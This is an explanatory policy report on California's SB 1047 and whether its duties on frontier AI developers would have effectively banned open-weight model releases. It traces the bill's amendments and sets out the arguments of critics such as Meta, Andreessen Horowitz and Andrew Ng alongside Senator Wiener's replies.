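# Would California's SB 1047 have amounted to a ban on open-weight frontier AI models?

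## The bill, open-weight release, and what "de facto ban" can mean

California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have required companies training the largest AI models to assess them for catastrophic risks and take precautions before releasing them. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill. Both houses of the California Legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

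Much of the dispute concerned open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data and code stay private. Opponents, including Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that no company could meet the bill's duties after publishing a model's parameters, so the bill would end open releases of frontier models, the most capable ones. Wiener and his supporters replied that it banned nothing. The two sides often meant different things by "ban". Telling those meanings apart requires knowing what publishing a model involves and how much the bill changed between February and August.

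### What a developer publishes when it publishes weights

A modern AI model is stored as a file that is mostly a very long list of numbers. The final text of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a "model weight" as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Training is expensive because the developer must run an enormous number of calculations, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on numbers), to find good values for the weights. Running the finished model costs far less, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can do it without the developer's help.

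Companies offer finished models to the public in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on the company's servers and users send requests over the internet. The company can log those requests, filter the answers, close accounts, fix faults or switch the model off for everyone. In an open-weight release, the company publishes the weights for download. People who download them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it, and can pass copies to others.

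They can also change it, commonly by fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data that alters the weights. Developers usually train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but more training can weaken or erase that refusal because it depends on the weights. Filters that a company runs on its own servers are not included in the file. The enrolled text (the version that went to the governor) calls changes to a model like these "post-training modification", a term that covers fine-tuning, giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. This list covers most of what open weights make possible, though the term applies to hosted models as well.

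Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior with far less data than the original training used. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) gave rough figures in its analysis of SB 1047. Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might not be reliable, put the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of that amount. A change in behavior does not necessarily mean a new dangerous ability, and the committee left open how much fine-tuning would turn a safe model into an unsafe one.

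The same committee described the general trade-off. Outsiders can examine an open model, which brings transparency and collective oversight, but they can also alter it for uses such as deepfake pornography or targeted propaganda. Closed models are harder to misuse but also harder for independent experts to inspect. The committee, like most of the California documents, wrote "open-source" where "open-weight" is more exact.

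A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Deleting the download page, changing the license for future users or releasing a safer version does not affect the copies people already have. Those copies run without contacting the developer, and their holders may be anonymous or abroad. At best, a license lets the developer sue them. An open-weight developer therefore has to take its precautions before release. It can in principle meet a legal duty to test a model first, but it mostly cannot meet a duty to monitor, correct or switch off copies afterwards, so the exact wording of the bill's duties mattered more to open developers than to anyone else.

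### What the bill was for, and how it reached the governor

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, with Senators Roth, Rubio and Stern as coauthors. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is tied to the Center for AI Safety, whose one-sentence statement in 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement.

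The bill targeted "critical harms", which the enrolled text defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be criminal for a person; and other harms of comparable gravity. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's (2024) *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, Wiener argued that models larger than any yet trained might cause such harms, that nobody could rule this out without testing, and that federal action looked doubtful. He did not claim that existing models could cause them.

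The enrolled bill applied to "covered models", at first those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to put cybersecurity protections in place, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and adopt and publish (with redactions) a written plan for testing and managing risk, called a safety and security protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Section 22603(c) forbade release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's provisions on operators of large computing clusters, whistleblower protections and a planned public computing cluster, CalCompute, have little bearing on open weights.

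Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, endorsed the bill. Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Chamber of Progress told the Senate committee that the bill would force developers to guard against every conceivable harm, including harms by third parties who later used the model. This complaint also covered closed models, but it applies most strongly to open ones.

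The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024 (Orrick, 2024). The Assembly then amended it heavily, with the last major round in mid-August after talks with industry. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day (Tech Policy Press). The Legislature presented the bill to the governor on 9 September (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024), and he vetoed it on 29 September.

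### The changes that mattered to open models

Critics of SB 1047 in April and in late August were attacking rather different texts. The Legislature produced twelve versions, counting the introduced and enrolled ones.

Under the version of 20 March, which the Senate committee analyzed, a developer had to accept the full set of duties unless it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a "hazardous capability", meaning that the model could enable one of the listed harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications. It then certified the result, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

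That version was severe for developers who publish weights. They had to count a capability as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The shutdown duty covered all copies and all derivative models on all computers and storage devices. A developer without a positive determination also had to keep revising its safeguards, as reasonably necessary, to ensure that users could not remove or bypass them. A developer that has released its weights cannot promise with much confidence that users won't do so, and it could not have met the shutdown duty if that duty is read literally.

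The table gives the later changes that affect open release. Its dates come from the committee analyses, Tech Policy Press, and three California Legislature prints of the bill: the April 2024 print (the 16 April version, judging by its place in the sequence), the 5 June version and the 22 August version. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* adds detail on the August changes.

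| Date (2024) | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April | "Positive safety determination" | "Limited duty exemption"; the hazardous capability test stays | California Legislature, April print |
| 5 June | Covered model: more than 10^26 FLOP, or performance expected to match such a model | More than 10^26 FLOP and a compute cost above $100 million | California Legislature, 5 June version |
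| 5 June | Developer must "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability | Developer must provide "reasonable assurance" that the model has none | California Legislature, 5 June version |
| 5 June | Shutdown reaches copies on any person's computers | Shutdown reaches copies on computers of the developer or of a computing cluster operator | California Legislature, 5 June version |
| 18 June (committee amendments; next version 20 June) | Limited duty exemption and "hazardous capability" test | No exemption; the bill refers throughout to the risk of "critical harm" | Assembly privacy committee |
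| 18 June | Shutdown as on 5 June | Shutdown reaches only those copies and derivatives that the developer controls | Assembly privacy committee |
| 18 June | Developer must "refrain" from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer may not release such a model | Assembly privacy committee |
| 15 August (next version 19 August) | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Tech Policy Press |
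| 15 August | Frontier Model Division | No division; a Board of Frontier Models remains | Tech Policy Press; TechRepublic |
| 15 August | Compliance certificates under penalty of perjury | Signed statements without that penalty | Tech Policy Press; TechRepublic |
| 15 August; in the text by 22 August | Whoever fine-tunes a covered model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP or more becomes its developer | The fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | TechRepublic; California Legislature, 22 August version |
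| Between 18 June and 22 August | Text defines "open-source artificial intelligence model" | No definition | Assembly privacy committee; California Legislature, 22 August version |

Of these amendments, the narrower full-shutdown requirement helped open developers most. The 5 June version still covered copies running on other people's computing clusters, except for models that users had obtained under a standard license rather than a negotiated one. The California Chamber of Commerce found that exclusion hard to interpret and insufficient. The Assembly privacy committee replaced the scheme with a simple test of whether the developer controlled the model, and told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", since downloaded models would contain no kill switch. This did less to reassure the companies that publish models, because the Chamber had also complained that developers might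 be liable for downstream uses they could not control, and the shutdown amendment did not change liability.

The June amendments tightened the bill in some ways and loosened it in others. They abolished the limited duty exemption, which under the 5 June version a developer could claim for a model no more capable than one outside the bill's scope that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. A large but unremarkable open-weight model might have qualified, which would have freed its publisher from most of the bill. From 18 June every developer of a covered model owed the full set of duties, however harmless the model. The committee also thought the older word "refrain" arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release a dangerous model, so it substituted a clear prohibition. But developers no longer had to show in advance that a model lacked a hazardous capability even after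 modification by experts. The enrolled text instead requires the testing procedure to assess the risks of post-training modification, and it reduces the duty to keep users from bypassing safeguards to a yearly re-evaluation.

The August change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care was smaller than it may seem. The 5 June version had already specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. That standard still required the developer to show something about the outcome, whereas reasonable care, the negligence standard, requires the developer to act as a reasonable person would in the circumstances. A standard based on conduct is easier to meet for a developer who cannot control what happens to a model after release.

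The $10 million floor directly helped people who use open weights, and only indirectly the company that publishes them. TechRepublic described it as protection for researchers who spend less than that on fine-tuning an open covered model, since they would not count as its developers. The enrolled text also uses the $10 million figure in its definition of a "covered model derivative" (an unmodified copy of a covered model, or one of several modified versions). Read literally, that clause excludes a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, though it is doubtful that the drafters intended this.

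Deleting the definition of an open-source model probably did not make the bill worse for open models. The definition covered models that are freely available and that anyone may freely modify and redistribute, but none of the duties that the Assembly committee listed in June depended on it. The administrative provisions did address openness, requiring the Frontier Model Division to consult an advisory committee on open-source AI. The division was removed in August, but the Board of Frontier Models kept a seat for the open-source community. Neither the June nor the August version of the bill had a separate rule for open models, lenient or strict, so the deletion removed no exemption.

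### Three senses of "de facto ban"

The phrase can mean that the law forbids open release outright, which this report calls *prohibition*. For example, a clause might say that no developer may publish the weights of a covered model. Reading the bill is enough to test this claim, and the Assembly committee was answering a claim of this kind when it wrote that the bill did not ban building or using AI above a certain compute threshold. The closest provision in the enrolled bill is section 22603(c), which applies to both hosted and published models, and only where the risk is unreasonable. That section would prohibit open release at the frontier only if every open frontier model had to count as dangerous, and the text alone is not enough to establish that.

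A law can also permit open release on conditions that no open developer can meet. These *impossible conditions* have the same effect as a prohibition for anyone who intends to obey the law. Identifying them takes technical facts as well as a reading of the text. The clearest case in the bill's history is the shutdown duty of March 2024, since a developer cannot stop copies on machines it does not control. No research could change this, because publishing a model's weights lets others run copies on their own machines. If developers cannot now meet a requirement that safeguards survive fine-tuning, they might be able to after some years of work, and the requirement would act as a ban only until then.

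To show that SB 1047 would have banned open weights in particular, a critic has to identify a condition that a developer could satisfy by hosting a model but not by publishing it. Conditions that no developer could satisfy should not count. The best-known early objection concerned a condition of this second type. In the spring, the industry coalition argued that the bill put developers in a "catch-22" because they had to train a model to test it but could not train it before making a safety determination. The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the bill required developers only to determine whether they could make the determination, and that those who could not (most of them, it expected) could go ahead under the other duties. The bill's wording supports the committee, but if the coalition had been right, the result would have been a ban on training frontier models of any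 kind.

A developer might be able to meet the bill's test for a model that would be harmless even with its safeguards removed, but not for a more capable one. The law would then set a ceiling on the capability of open models. Whether that is fairly called a "ban on open-weight frontier models" depends on where the ceiling falls relative to the frontier, which changes over time.

The remaining sense is *deterrence*, in which release is lawful and a careful developer could comply, but companies still decide against it because of the legal exposure. That decision depends on potential penalties and damages, uncertainty about what a court would accept, the cost of audits and lawyers, and the value of the release to the company. Deterrence comes in degrees. One company may drop an open release that another, with more to gain, goes through with, and "ban" would be an odd word if several large developers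 kept publishing. Some of the August amendments mainly affect deterrence, including the removal of the perjury penalty and the reduction, reported by Tech Policy Press, in the attorney general's power to seek civil penalties before any harm has occurred.

California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, as the Senate committee noted in its summary of existing law, and that rule would have applied to developers with or without SB 1047. An argument that the bill would have banned open release by deterrence can therefore count only the legal risk it would have added to what a developer already faced by publishing the same weights in California.

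## The case that the bill would have ended open-weight frontier releases

Critics of SB 1047 argued that the bill made a developer responsible for harm that other people did with copies and modified versions of its model. Once a developer publishes weights, they said, it cannot monitor, recall or patch those versions, and anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. They concluded that the developer could not meet its duty under the bill, so a prudent company would not release its weights.

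Few critics made the whole argument. Some thought compliance was impossible, while others thought nobody could know in advance what would count as compliance. Their forecasts ranged from "significant harm" to the death of open-source AI. Like the legislature, most of them wrote "open-source" when they meant open-weight. Most also wrote before 15 August 2024, while the bill still required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm.

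### The argument step by step

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the most complete version of this case in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July 2024 just after Meta released Llama 3.1, then the most powerful open-weight model. Lee was writing about the bill as amended in June, which required a developer to write a safety and security protocol giving reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The same rule applied to models that other people made by fine-tuning the original.

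Lee noted that Meta probably could not stop someone from downloading a Llama model and fine-tuning away its refusals to help with cyberattacks, scams or bomb-making. Yet the bill could have required Meta to certify that the modified version posed no unreasonable risk. He concluded that Meta might have to keep the weights private to comply.

Lee drew an analogy with trucks. Someone can make a truck bomb with fertilizer and diesel fuel, so a manufacturer that had to certify that nobody would use its trucks to cause a critical harm might be unable to sell any. Lee thought it quite plausible that someone would use a future language model in a cyberattack causing more than $500 million of damage. But the same model might help many more people find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and he could not tell whether SB 1047 let a developer defend a release by citing these benefits.

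The last step of the argument is about how companies respond to legal uncertainty. If a law has several plausible readings and some carry millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer advises caution. Lee wrote that for Meta, this would mean publishing no weights for models above the bill's thresholds. The argument therefore doesn't require compliance to be impossible. A court might eventually accept Meta's precautions as adequate, but Meta would have to decide before any court had ruled, and it couldn't withdraw the weights if the ruling went against it.

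Lee wrote that the bill "really could discourage" large open-weight releases, but he accepted that strict rules would make sense if large models did threaten humanity's existence. The critics' case therefore rests partly on a view of how dangerous the next models would be. After employees of leading AI companies wrote to Governor Newsom in September in support of the bill, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported.

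### Critics who thought no open developer could comply

The claim that open-weight developers could not comply goes back at least to May 2024 and the AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. IBM and Meta had launched the alliance with more than 50 other organizations to promote open AI development. The bill's shutdown duty then covered all derivative models, and the alliance found nothing in the text explaining how anyone could carry it out after a third party had downloaded the weights. A developer could avoid the duty through the limited duty exemption, but the test for hazardous capabilities covered any that outside experts could add by modifying the model. Since fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything", the alliance considered the test nearly impossible to pass.

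This differs from Lee's point. Fine-tuning that removes a refusal exposes an ability the model already had, which the developer could have tested for before release. But if fine-tuning adds knowledge the model lacked, tests of the original model may miss the danger entirely. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), issued on 23 August by a business coalition the chamber led, gives an example in which a third party fine-tunes a model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons data that the original developer never used. A developer that had to answer for such a case would need to guard against far more than the loss of its own safeguards.

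The alliance said the legislation seemed intended to freeze open-source AI at its 2024 level. It warned that liability for all kinds of downstream uses would make open releases "unviable" unless the legislature limited developers' obligations to cases where they have control. It also asked for a usable exemption for responsible open developers and for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. The June amendments added the control limit only to the shutdown duty, and the bill never gained a general exception for open models.

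In June a group of mostly free-market policy organizations, including the International Center for Law & Economics, the R Street Institute and the Abundance Institute, wrote to Wiener and the legislature about the 5 June version of the bill, which combined the limited duty exemption with the new $100 million cost threshold. They read the exemption as requiring a guarantee, even before training began, that nobody could misuse the model. They said that civil and criminal liability on these terms was incompatible with how people had distributed open-source software for decades. Their forecast was more careful than most in saying that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but amounted to "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier." On this account, open developers could still publish models up to roughly the 2024 level while closed developers moved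 beyond it.

Meta also wrote in June, through Rob Sherman, a vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy. According to the California politics newsletter *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), this was the first time the company had spoken out on state regulation of AI. Sherman argued that the bill would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, and that this risk would discourage companies from keeping their technology open. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint about "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". He also objected that no benchmarks existed for the safety testing the bill called for, which would have been a problem for closed developers too. Meta had more to say about this than most critics because its future releases were chiefly in question,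 and it had an obvious commercial interest in the answer. Even so, Sherman did not say the bill would ban open releases.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) made the most measured version of the impossibility argument in a letter to Wiener on 8 August, before that month's amendments. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face runs the main website where developers share them. They said the bill required developers to certify outcomes that would be "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify." The developer of a word processor, they argued, cannot reasonably assure the authorities that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and the authorities should not expect the makers of general-purpose tools to control what users do. They added that trying to do so would seriously harm users' rights, including privacy.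 To control how an open model is used, its developer would have to monitor people who now run it on their own machines.

They were particularly concerned that the duty to identify tests and test results providing reasonable assurance against critical harm extended to covered model derivatives. A developer can test the model it has built, but most of its derivatives do not exist when the model is released. They asked the legislature to define reasonable assurance further, set rules for updating the thresholds, broaden the bill's definition of open source and divide responsibility according to what each party could technically do. They supported the bill's goals and welcomed CalCompute, but believed that without significant changes to its fundamental structure the bill would do "significant harm to the open-source community". They did not claim that it would end open releases.

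### Critics who thought nobody could know the standard

Andrew Ng, the machine learning researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, argued less that compliance was impossible than that developers would be unsure what it required. His open letter to readers, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, discussed a version of the bill from between the June and August amendments, which still contained the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division. He objected that developers had to describe the critical harms a model might reasonably cause or enable, although leading researchers disagreed about what those were. Some developers also had to put in place "appropriate" protections against misuse and unsafe modification of the model and all its derivatives, although those researchers also disagreed about what would protect a model.

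Ng then described how a developer might release a model with safeguards it sincerely considered reasonable, only for an aggressive prosecutor to persuade a jury a few years later, when opinions about AI had changed, that they were not. Ng wrote that some developers would hire expensive lawyers and consultants to prepare for this, and others would "simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products." The objection applies to any developer, but an open developer is more exposed because it cannot update the safeguards on copies already in circulation. The August amendments removed the perjury penalty but kept the word "reasonable", so this objection still applied.

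LeCun made the starkest public forecast. In a 12 July post recommending one of Ng's arguments against SB 1047, he wrote that the bill "would essentially kill open source AI" (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). The post did not itself explain how the bill would do this, and Ng's letter describes frightened developers more than an outright end to open source.

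The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), known as a16z, combined the argument from legal uncertainty with a claim that the bill favored closed models. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, replying to Wiener's letter of 1 July. He complained that the bill did not say how far short of certainty "reasonable assurance" could fall. Courts might eventually settle the question, he argued, but until they did, uncertainty would discourage development in the years when it mattered most.

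Ramaswamy saw an additional hazard for open models in the guidelines that the advisory committee on open-source AI could issue. These might not have the force of law, but courts and regulators often use official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable. The attorney general could therefore sue an open developer that followed every industry-wide rule but departed from guidelines that closed developers did not have to consider. Ramaswamy found nothing in the bill to offset this except a mention of tax credits, which the legislature would have to enact separately. He called Wiener's claim that the bill offered protections for open source "just not true."

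### The "kill switch"

Critics called the full-shutdown duty a "kill switch". The AI Alliance argued in May that a developer could not carry out this duty after publishing a model's weights. The June amendments limited the duty to what the developer controls, but Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz argued that this limit applied only to covered model derivatives, so a developer still had to be able to shut down the covered model itself wherever it was running. (The enrolled text lists unmodified copies among the derivatives, which makes this reading harder to defend.) The capability also had to exist before training began, when a developer might not know whether its model would be covered. He therefore thought that in practice every model would need a kill switch, which hackers could exploit as they can a backdoor in encryption. He also noted that the attorney general could seek a court order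 to shut down or delete a model, so startups that had built on it might suddenly lose access.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, published on 6 August, that programmers who build on open models would hesitate to write code and collaborate if they feared that someone could delete the programs they had downloaded. She wrote that the shutdown switch would "devastate the open-source community". On this argument, the loss of trust would do damage even if companies kept releasing open models. But the argument holds only if the shutdown duty covers downloaded copies, because businesses that use a hosted model already accept that its developer can cut them off.

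Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same point a day later in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). No entrepreneur, she wrote, would want to build a product around a system whose developer could shut it down at any time. Her main argument about release was that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model downstream, and that "the natural response from developers will be to stop releasing open-source models." She allowed that the risks of publishing potentially dangerous models might justify such a precaution, but thought the evidence was against it. She cited a July report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which recommended monitoring open-weight models but not restricting them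 for the time being.

Lofgren cited Meta's recent decision not to release advanced multimodal models in Europe, because of the rules there, as evidence that companies do hold models back. Ramaswamy cited the same decision and a similar one by Apple. These cases show that large companies will withhold a product from a market over regulation. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop publishing weights everywhere, since Meta withheld its models from a single region under different rules.

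### Thresholds that would catch more models over time

No open-weight model in 2024 was large enough for the bill to cover. According to Meta, training the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half of the 10^26 at which the bill began to apply. Critics therefore focused on later models, and several argued that the thresholds would soon cover a great many.

Ramaswamy, writing for Andreessen Horowitz, gave the most numbers. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, he wrote that developers had trained fewer than ten models with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2021 and more than forty in 2023, and that training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a successor to the largest Llama 3.1 model would pass 10^26 FLOP in about eight months. He considered the $100 million cost condition largely meaningless because early-stage AI startups routinely spent more than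 that on training. He compared the thresholds with 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" that would now apply to smartphones. He also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the bill applied that threshold to fine-tuning a covered model, not to training a new one.

In their August letter, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face said they expected startups, researchers and universities to pass the threshold soon. They also worried that the Frontier Model Division could redefine covered models from January 2027 without having to relax the definition as models proved safe. Li accepted that academic models fell below the thresholds, but she wanted much more public investment in AI and thought it would bring universities under the bill.

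The cost condition weakens this argument, as some of the critics noticed. Lee, in Understanding AI, estimated that 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million in 2024. As computing became cheaper, companies could train more powerful models without reaching the $100 million threshold, which regulators could not change. He thought the provision might make the bill toothless. The organizations behind the June coalition letter objected that a company that trained a covered model would be regulated in perpetuity, while a competitor that waited six months might train an equivalent one for less and have no obligations under the bill.

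### Who depends on open releases

Critics also argued that if the bill led a few large companies to stop releasing their models, it could harm thousands of organizations that it did not regulate. Most startups and universities can't afford to train a frontier model, so they use the ones that larger companies give away. Lofgren said that smaller companies have access to many advanced models because bigger companies have made them available.

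LeCun put this most bluntly in a remark quoted in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024). He warned that without open-source AI, neither startups nor academic work on large models could survive, and said, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." The AI Alliance offered some evidence of this dependence, reporting that users had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 models derived from it to Hugging Face. These figures show wide use, but not how many users could have managed with a smaller or hosted model.

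Li argued that universities would suffer because computer science students learn by studying open-weight models and academic researchers already have far less data and computing power than the large companies. The coalition wrote in its June letter that open models had also been essential to safety research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer). Lee expected that if training costs rose above $100 million, but not so high that Meta abandoned open release for its own reasons, the market would split into a closed tier of stronger models and an open tier of much weaker ones.

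Some of the people making this case stood to gain from it. Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. Lovely, who supported the bill, pointed out that the firm had backed Li's startup and invested in OpenAI and Facebook, and that its cofounder Marc Andreessen sat on Facebook's board. These interests do not make the argument wrong, and Mozilla and the university researchers who made similar points had less obvious stakes. But the dependence argument shows only how much harm would follow if open releases stopped. Whether SB 1047 would have stopped them depends on the earlier steps.

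### The objection after the August amendments

The August amendments removed several of the critics' targets, including the perjury penalty, the Frontier Model Division and the reasonable assurance standard. Wiener cited the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, and an earlier provision limiting duties to models "controlled by the developer", as answers to the open-source community, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Many critics were not satisfied. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Li co-directed, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the changes seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for academic institutions and open-source communities. SC Media reported that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called them "window dressing".

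The California Chamber of Commerce coalition objected to the new reasonable care standard in its alert of 23 August, which claimed that the bill imposed "untenable liability risks" on developers, "foreclosing open-sourcing large models." It compared the bill to a law that required engine designers to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous product with their engines, and made them automatically liable if somebody did. Such a law would be stricter than reasonable care. The coalition made a better argument when it asked whether releasing a model is ever reasonable if the developer cannot completely rule out that a third party will later use it for a critical harm.

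Critics said that an open developer could not give reasonable assurance about what strangers would do with its model. Under reasonable care, a negligence standard, a court would examine the developer's own conduct, and the most consequential thing an open developer does is publish its weights. If a plaintiff persuaded the court that a careful company would have kept them private, testing the model beforehand would not protect the developer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote in September that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable, and that the safest guess would be to do what everyone else was doing. Chilson was worried about uniform safety practices and did not mention open weights, but where most frontier developers keep their weights private, imitating them means not publishing.

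Other critics repeated their conclusion with less argument. On 22 August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill's requirements would be "perhaps impossible to comply with" given the dynamic nature of open-source AI, but it did not say which requirements it meant. The AI Alliance urged a veto and said that its concerns from May remained. By then, however, the legislature had deleted the exemption the Alliance had found unusable and had narrowed the shutdown duty.

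In a letter to the Assembly speaker on 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in Congress, praised the amendments as great improvements but still opposed the bill (Lofgren and Eshoo 2024). They said it would "create incentives" for developers to move to closed development of highly capable systems, a softer claim than Lofgren's prediction twelve days earlier that developers would stop releasing open models. They also doubted that restricting open release would protect anyone, because a developer in another state could publish a dangerous derivative and Californians could download it.

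Mozilla made a different argument after the bill passed at the end of August. In its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), it thanked Wiener for many positive changes and did not mention certifying the behavior of derivatives. It objected to the new Board of Frontier Models' power over the computing thresholds, because the bill did not require the board to update them as AI proved safe. Mozilla thought this would probably harm the open-source community, and asked Newsom to consider the "serious harm" the bill might do. EleutherAI and Hugging Face did not join the statement.

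The broadest late opposition came from a September *Open Letter* to Newsom, which had 228 signatories by mid-month. LeCun, Berkeley's Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez, and Stanford's Surya Ganguli signed it. The letter said only that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", but some signatories went further in added comments. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill the open-source development of models. Nvidia researcher Siddhartha Jain said that open language models relied on large organizations, for which publishing weights would become far too risky. Danielle Fong, who ran an energy company, wrote that "reasonable care is insufficiently clear." These comments are opinions of a sentence or two, with no analysis of the amended text.

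Newsom raised a milder version of the objection. On 17 September, twelve days before he vetoed the bill, he expressed concern about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to Covington & Burling. After the veto, Meta told The Verge that the bill would have "broken the state’s long tradition of fostering open-source development."

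## The case that the bill left open release lawful

Supporters of SB 1047 mostly pointed to the bill's text to argue that it was not a ban. It covered no open-weight model that existed in 2024, and it required no license or approval before release. The duty to shut down a model applied only while the developer controlled it. The bill required developers to take reasonable care, which negligence law already demands, and counted only harms that they had caused or materially enabled. Some supporters accepted that these rules might still prevent some open releases, and thought those releases should be prevented.

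### Wiener's replies from May to August

Senator Wiener first addressed at length whether the bill banned open source in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (20 May 2024), where he wrote, "Absolutely not." He said developers could train and deploy any model without a license, and people tinkering with open weights at home had no duties under the bill. The requirements applied only to the original developer of a model more powerful than any that then existed. That developer had to test for a few extremely hazardous capabilities and, if it found any, take reasonable precautions when releasing the model. Otherwise it was "in the clear." Wiener thought the next generation of frontier models probably wouldn't have such capabilities and that perhaps none ever would.

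He also wrote that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had open-sourced its model, so it was "more friendly to open source developers than closed source developers." That describes his intention better than the bill's text at the time, which did not include this limit until the June amendments. At a town hall before those amendments, Wiener promised to clarify the bill. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reports that he also said there that developers would not be liable for the effects of a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned.

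On 1 July Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He called their claim that SB 1047 would "effectively ban open source releases" "false". He also quoted a more exact version of the charge, that the "kill switch" and the safety evaluation requirements "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development." He replied that the June amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession, and that he believed the bill had never required more. He also mentioned the planned advisory council on open source and the open-source seat on the board. But he did not answer the charge about safety evaluations, that a developer might be unable to pass one for a model that strangers could modify.

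Wiener argued in the same letter that injured people could already sue the developer of any model, large or small, while SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue, and only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs." This understated the bill's reach, because even after the August amendments weakened enforcement, the attorney general could seek penalties for a violation that posed an imminent risk and could ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

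Wiener took the same position on 25 July at Y Combinator's headquarters, two days after Meta released Llama 3.1. "Our goal here is not to shut down open source," he said, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report that GovTech republished as *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*. Jeremy Nixon, a startup founder, asked whether the bill might stifle future model releases, as he said regulation had done in the European Union. Wiener thought this unlikely because his bill was much narrower than the European law. Andrew Ng, who spoke next, compared the bill to a rule requiring makers of electric motors to ensure that nobody used the motors illegally, and said he would stop making motors under such a rule. His objection was about how developers would react to the bill, whatever Wiener's aims were.

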